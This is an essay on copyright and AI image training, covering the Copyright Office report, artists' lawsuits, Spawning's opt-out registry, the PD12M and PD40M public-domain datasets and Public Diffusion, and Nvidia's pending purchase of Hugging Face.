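The US Copyright Office released a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. It was most doubtful that fair use would cover companies that use vast amounts of copyrighted work commercially to produce competing material, especially if they obtained the work illegally. The report does not bind the courts.

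The Office wanted the market for licences to develop without government intervention for the time being. If the market failed for some kinds of work, it suggested that Congress consider extended collective licensing, in which one organisation grants licences for a whole field, including the work of makers who never joined, unless they opt out. A small developer could then get permission from one place, which would address much of the worry about finding owners. The system would keep the opt-out default that Ortiz objected to, but makers would be paid.

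### Payment, disclosure and free data

Lawsuits have produced payments and disclosures that voluntary promises have not. Authors got $1.5 billion from Anthropic, whereas the opt-out agreement paid artists nothing, and nobody outside the two companies has been able to confirm how many pictures Stability AI removed. The authors' case also revealed that Anthropic had stored over seven million pirated books. Plaintiffs can ask a court to order a company to hand over its records, which a registry cannot do.

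A class action also reverses the default that weakened Spawning's registry. In an American class action for damages, people who fit the class definition are normally included unless they ask to leave. An illustrator who has never heard of the Andersen case could benefit if the court certifies a class that covers her, although she might still have to file a claim to be paid.

Litigation is slow and expensive, and it does not always establish the facts. After the London judgment, Getty said in a statement carried by BusinessCloud that it had "invested millions of pounds" to pursue a single company, and it asked governments for stronger transparency rules. Even after a full trial, the judge made no finding on how many of Getty's works had been used to train Stable Diffusion. Dryhurst got an answer from Stability AI within months. In early 2023, an artist who wanted to keep her pictures out of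 the next model could not have waited for a court ruling.

Artists who delay suing risk missing the legal deadline. EVOX Productions, a supplier of car photographs, is suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 of its pictures. In October 2026, three of the defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing in part that EVOX had sued too late, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). If the court agrees, artists who waited to see whether voluntary promises worked may also be too late.

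Anyone who argues that strict copyright entrenches large companies also has to explain why power became so concentrated without it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies Dryhurst named to SLEEK, grew to their present size before any American court had required a licence to train a generative model. Free data is at least as useful to a large company as to a start-up, because the large company has more computers to process it and more customers to sell the results to. It also doesn't have to share anything in return. OpenAI, for example, did not release the training images for CLIP or DALL-E 2.

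The argument is strongest against a rule that makes developers pay a fixed price for every work before training begins. Such a rule would hurt open developers most, and it could result if the artists win. But copyright fees can also depend on what a developer earns. Dryhurst and Herndon did this with Holly+, which took a share only when people sold their songs. Under a similar rule for training data, someone who gives a model away would pay very little, while a company that makes billions from one would pay a great deal.

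## Open models and the public-domain alternative

Dryhurst responds to the power of large AI companies by supporting open models and helping to build one. In the SLEEK interview, Meier asked him about academics who see AI itself as fascist. He said AI could be used for authoritarian ends, as a flying car could, but that this did not make the technology authoritarian. He was worried about concentrated power, not the people who run the companies.

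Dryhurst thought that anyone who opposed authoritarian power should support open and decentralised alternatives. He and Herndon had turned down many chances to put their names to projects they did not believe in.

Dryhurst told Meier that he uses closed models, including GPT and Claude, to help him through research papers. He also praised the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, a set of principles that, in his summary, includes not keeping people on the service longer than necessary. But Anthropic can rewrite those principles, and Claude's users would have to accept the change or leave, whereas people who have downloaded an open model can keep the version they like.

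Large companies also release open models, but nobody can make them continue. A small developer who wants to train a model independently needs data, which Spawning set out to supply.

### Source.Plus and PD12M

At its launch in 2022, Spawning planned a standard called Source+ for recording artists' wishes. It later gave a similar name, Source.Plus, to an online library of public-domain images. CogDogBlog quotes the company's description of it as "an easy and consenting alternative" to training on copyrighted work in the styles of working artists. Nick Padgett of Spawning said in Exline's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, an interview from around late 2024, that a public-domain model had been the idea since the company began, but that it first had to build the tools for consent and for sorting images. If he is right, the public-domain work was not a retreat from the opt-out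 agreement, although Spawning said little about it in 2022.

Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Public Domain 12M* how they made PD12M, the first large dataset of public-domain images. They collected 23.1 million images from museums, libraries and archives, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons (Wikipedia's media library) and 3.2 million from iNaturalist (a site for sharing wildlife photographs). They accepted only images marked as public domain or CC0, a notice that creators use to give up their rights in a work. Many other Creative Commons licences require credit to the creator, and the law is unsettled on whether a generated image can meet that condition.

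They also checked the web addresses against the Do Not Train registry, which by October 2024 covered about two billion addresses, and found no refusals. Hugging Face had run the same check on CC3M, an older Google dataset of web images, and found refusals for 25.4 per cent of it. This documents Hugging Face's use of the registry to count refusals, but not to remove the pictures.

The team then cut the 38 million images to 12.4 million. They removed duplicates, very small pictures and sexual or derogatory material, and identified 8.7 million scans of printed or written pages. Finally, they scored the images with a model trained on people's ratings and dropped those in the bottom half. They chose the final size to match another Google dataset, so the public domain can supply more than 12.4 million images.

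A model called Florence-2 generated new captions for some 29 million images. This took eight graphics processors about 18 days, a modest amount of computing by industry standards. Florence-2 might caption an old painting with the name of a living artist who works in a similar style. A generator trained on that caption would then respond to the artist's name as if it had been trained on her work. Meyer and colleagues therefore deleted the names of artists still living after 1954. They used Midjourney's list of artists, for which they cite a court filing in a lawsuit against that company.

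Spawning has much more control over PD12M than it had over the datasets in the opt-out agreement because it keeps copies of the pictures, whereas LAION published web addresses. Anyone can flag an image on Source.Plus, and it stays hidden until Spawning reviews it. Spawning then restores the image or replaces it with a similar one and records the change, but people who have already downloaded the dataset keep the old version. Open Future, in *PD12M* (2024), praised the platform's "exemplary level of transparency" about where its images came from.

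PD12M still depends on scraped data and on large companies. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that Florence-2, which they used to caption the images, was trained on copyrighted material, and they knew of no captioning model trained only on the public domain. They sorted the images with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private. Google gave them computing credits, and Amazon hosts the image files.

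### PD40M and Public Diffusion

The larger dataset, PD40M, was part of Starmirror, Herndon and Dryhurst's exhibition at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin in October 2025. The gallery's booklet, *Starmirror* (2025), describes PD40M as 40 million high-quality images and the largest public-domain image dataset ever assembled. Dryhurst told Mackay that it was "basically all of them". The total is close to the 38 million images Spawning had collected before it made PD12M. If PD40M is mostly the same collection, it probably includes many of the scans and less attractive pictures that Spawning left out of PD12M.

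Spawning is training an image generator, Public Diffusion, on this material. Jordan Meyer told Exline that it resembled Stable Diffusion but that Spawning had designed it for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of new pictures to teach it their subject or style. Spawning also gave it details that cameras record, such as the lens and aperture, so that a user could ask for a particular aperture even in a landscape painting.

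The public domain has large gaps. Meyer and colleagues note that digitised collections contain too much Western and older material, which makes them less useful for contemporary subjects. Meyer told Exline that the team had found "something like 10 corgis", so Public Diffusion could not interpret a request for one. He cited research suggesting that a model needs about 600 images to learn a new concept thoroughly.

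Herndon and Dryhurst made this shortage part of their exhibition by letting visitors download an app that sends people out to photograph things missing from the dataset. Filling in 10,000 missing concepts at 600 photographs per concept would take six million photographs, about half as many as PD12M contains. A large public project could reasonably take that on, though it is a lot to ask of gallery visitors.

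Meyer had hoped to release the model for public download in 2025. That November, Dryhurst told Mackay that Spawning was still training it and that the exhibition contained "a snippet" of it. Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026), from June, calls it a "proof of concept". That month, Spawning's Hugging Face page listed five datasets, none named PD40M, and no public models. It is unclear whether Spawning has released the model since. The public cannot run or adapt it until Spawning releases the parameters, although KW Institute for Contemporary Art describes it as "owned by no one, and by all".

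### Whether public-domain data is enough

No independent test compares Public Diffusion with models trained on scraped images. Meyer thought it could perform "as well as any model" on subjects in its training data, but called it much more limited than Stable Diffusion.

Better evidence comes from other developers. *CommonCanvas* (2023) trained a family of open models on about 70 million Creative Commons images, less than 3 per cent of LAION's collection. People who compared the results rated the largest model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2, but Meyer told Exline that its photographs could look "washy" and its paintings lacked detail. Stable Diffusion 2 also dates from 2022, so matching it would not satisfy many users today. And because many of the images carried conditions such as attribution, strict copyright might prevent developers from using some of them too.

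Willison, in *mitsua-diffusion-one*, welcomed an even earlier model, a 2023 one trained from scratch on public-domain images and others used with permission. He had long wanted to try what he called a "vegan" model. Freepik, in *F Lite*, announced an open model trained on licensed pictures and presented it as proof that developers could build one without unlimited resources. However, Freepik is a stock-image company and started with a picture library, which an illustrator or a university lab does not have.

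Open developers have since improved on these results. *i1*, a June 2026 paper, presents a three-billion-parameter image model that matches leading performance, with publicly available data and code. But a developer can publish a dataset without having permission for everything in it, so openness alone does not show that a model could exist under strict copyright.

The evidence on image models points against the strongest version of Dryhurst's fear, that strict copyright would leave them to a handful of companies. Developers with far less money than Google have already trained image models on free or licensed pictures. Dryhurst made part of this case when he told Mackay that PD40M was "sufficient to be able to begin training models on". He can hold both views only if he means that small developers could train models, but not ones good enough to compete.

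That weaker claim is plausible. A general-purpose image generator has to be able to depict corgis, neon signs and this year's clothes, and a company that can license or commission pictures of them would have a clear advantage. Small developers would also lose some of their tools if courts decided that captioning models such as Florence-2 infringed copyright. The image datasets are little evidence about language models, which are the main products of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies he named to Meier.

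Public Diffusion's delay does not settle the matter. Spawning had its data by late 2024, and a shortage of money or computing power could have delayed the model as easily as a shortage of pictures. If so, relaxing copyright would not have helped much.

### Imitation by fine-tuning

For an artist, the main objection to open models is that anyone can download one and fine-tune it to imitate her work, and nobody can take the downloaded copy back. Training the original model on public-domain pictures does not prevent this. Meyer told Exline that fine-tuning should be able to add styles that were missing from Public Diffusion's training data, such as anime. Meyer thought a model needed 600 pictures, and the illustrator Iris Luckhaus had more than five times that many in LAION-5B.

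Spawning hoped artists would use the same technique to earn money, by fine-tuning Public Diffusion on their own work and offering the result on Source.Plus as a "style plug-in". Artists would set the price and receive most of the subscription fees. Padgett considered it an advantage that the model lacked modern styles, because a plug-in would then belong fully to the artist and not partly to "a bunch of other modern artists". These terms are close to those of Holly+. But Source.Plus could only control what people offered there, so someone who downloaded the model could still use Luckhaus's drawings to make a rival plug-in without paying her.

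Dryhurst has not answered this objection directly in his main interviews. He came closest in the SLEEK interview, when he brought up Donald Trump's AI-made propaganda videos. He accepted that AI made such videos easier to produce, but asked what sort of authority could forbid offensive ones and warned that creating such an authority would itself come close to authoritarianism. This fits Spawning's 2022 decision not to go after individual imitators.

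His warning is a good reason not to police what people do on their own computers. It is much less persuasive when someone sells imitations, because a law could target the seller without controlling the software. He also told Meier that making a single image is worth much less once machines can produce an endless supply, and that he and Herndon would rather design models and the rules around them. An illustrator paid by the picture may not have that choice.

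Releasing Public Diffusion would probably add little to the harm, because would-be imitators already have Stable Diffusion. The objection is stronger against future open models that need fewer examples or copy more accurately. The owner of a closed model can block an artist's name or withdraw a feature after complaints, so artists lose some protection when a developer releases the parameters. To make his case for open models, Dryhurst needs to show that the benefits of spreading power more widely outweigh this loss of protection.

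### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most developers find and download open models on Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. The Xinhua news agency also reported the agreement, in a story China Daily carried as *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.93b* (2026). The sale is pending, and Nvidia aims to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

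Reuters reported in October that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

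Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise, since people who train and run open models often buy its hardware. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, which holds more than three million models and 500,000 datasets. After the sale, one company would sell the chips, publish many of the models and own the main place to get them. Dryhurst's worry about concentrated power would then apply to the distribution of open models as well as to closed models.

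People would keep the copies they already have after a change of owner, so the permanence that troubles artists would protect users here. Developers could move their files to another host, though new developers would struggle to attract people to a site few had heard of. Artists have no such fallback for their opt-outs, because Nvidia could drop any check against Spawning's registry once it owned the site. Huang did not mention opt-outs in his announcement.
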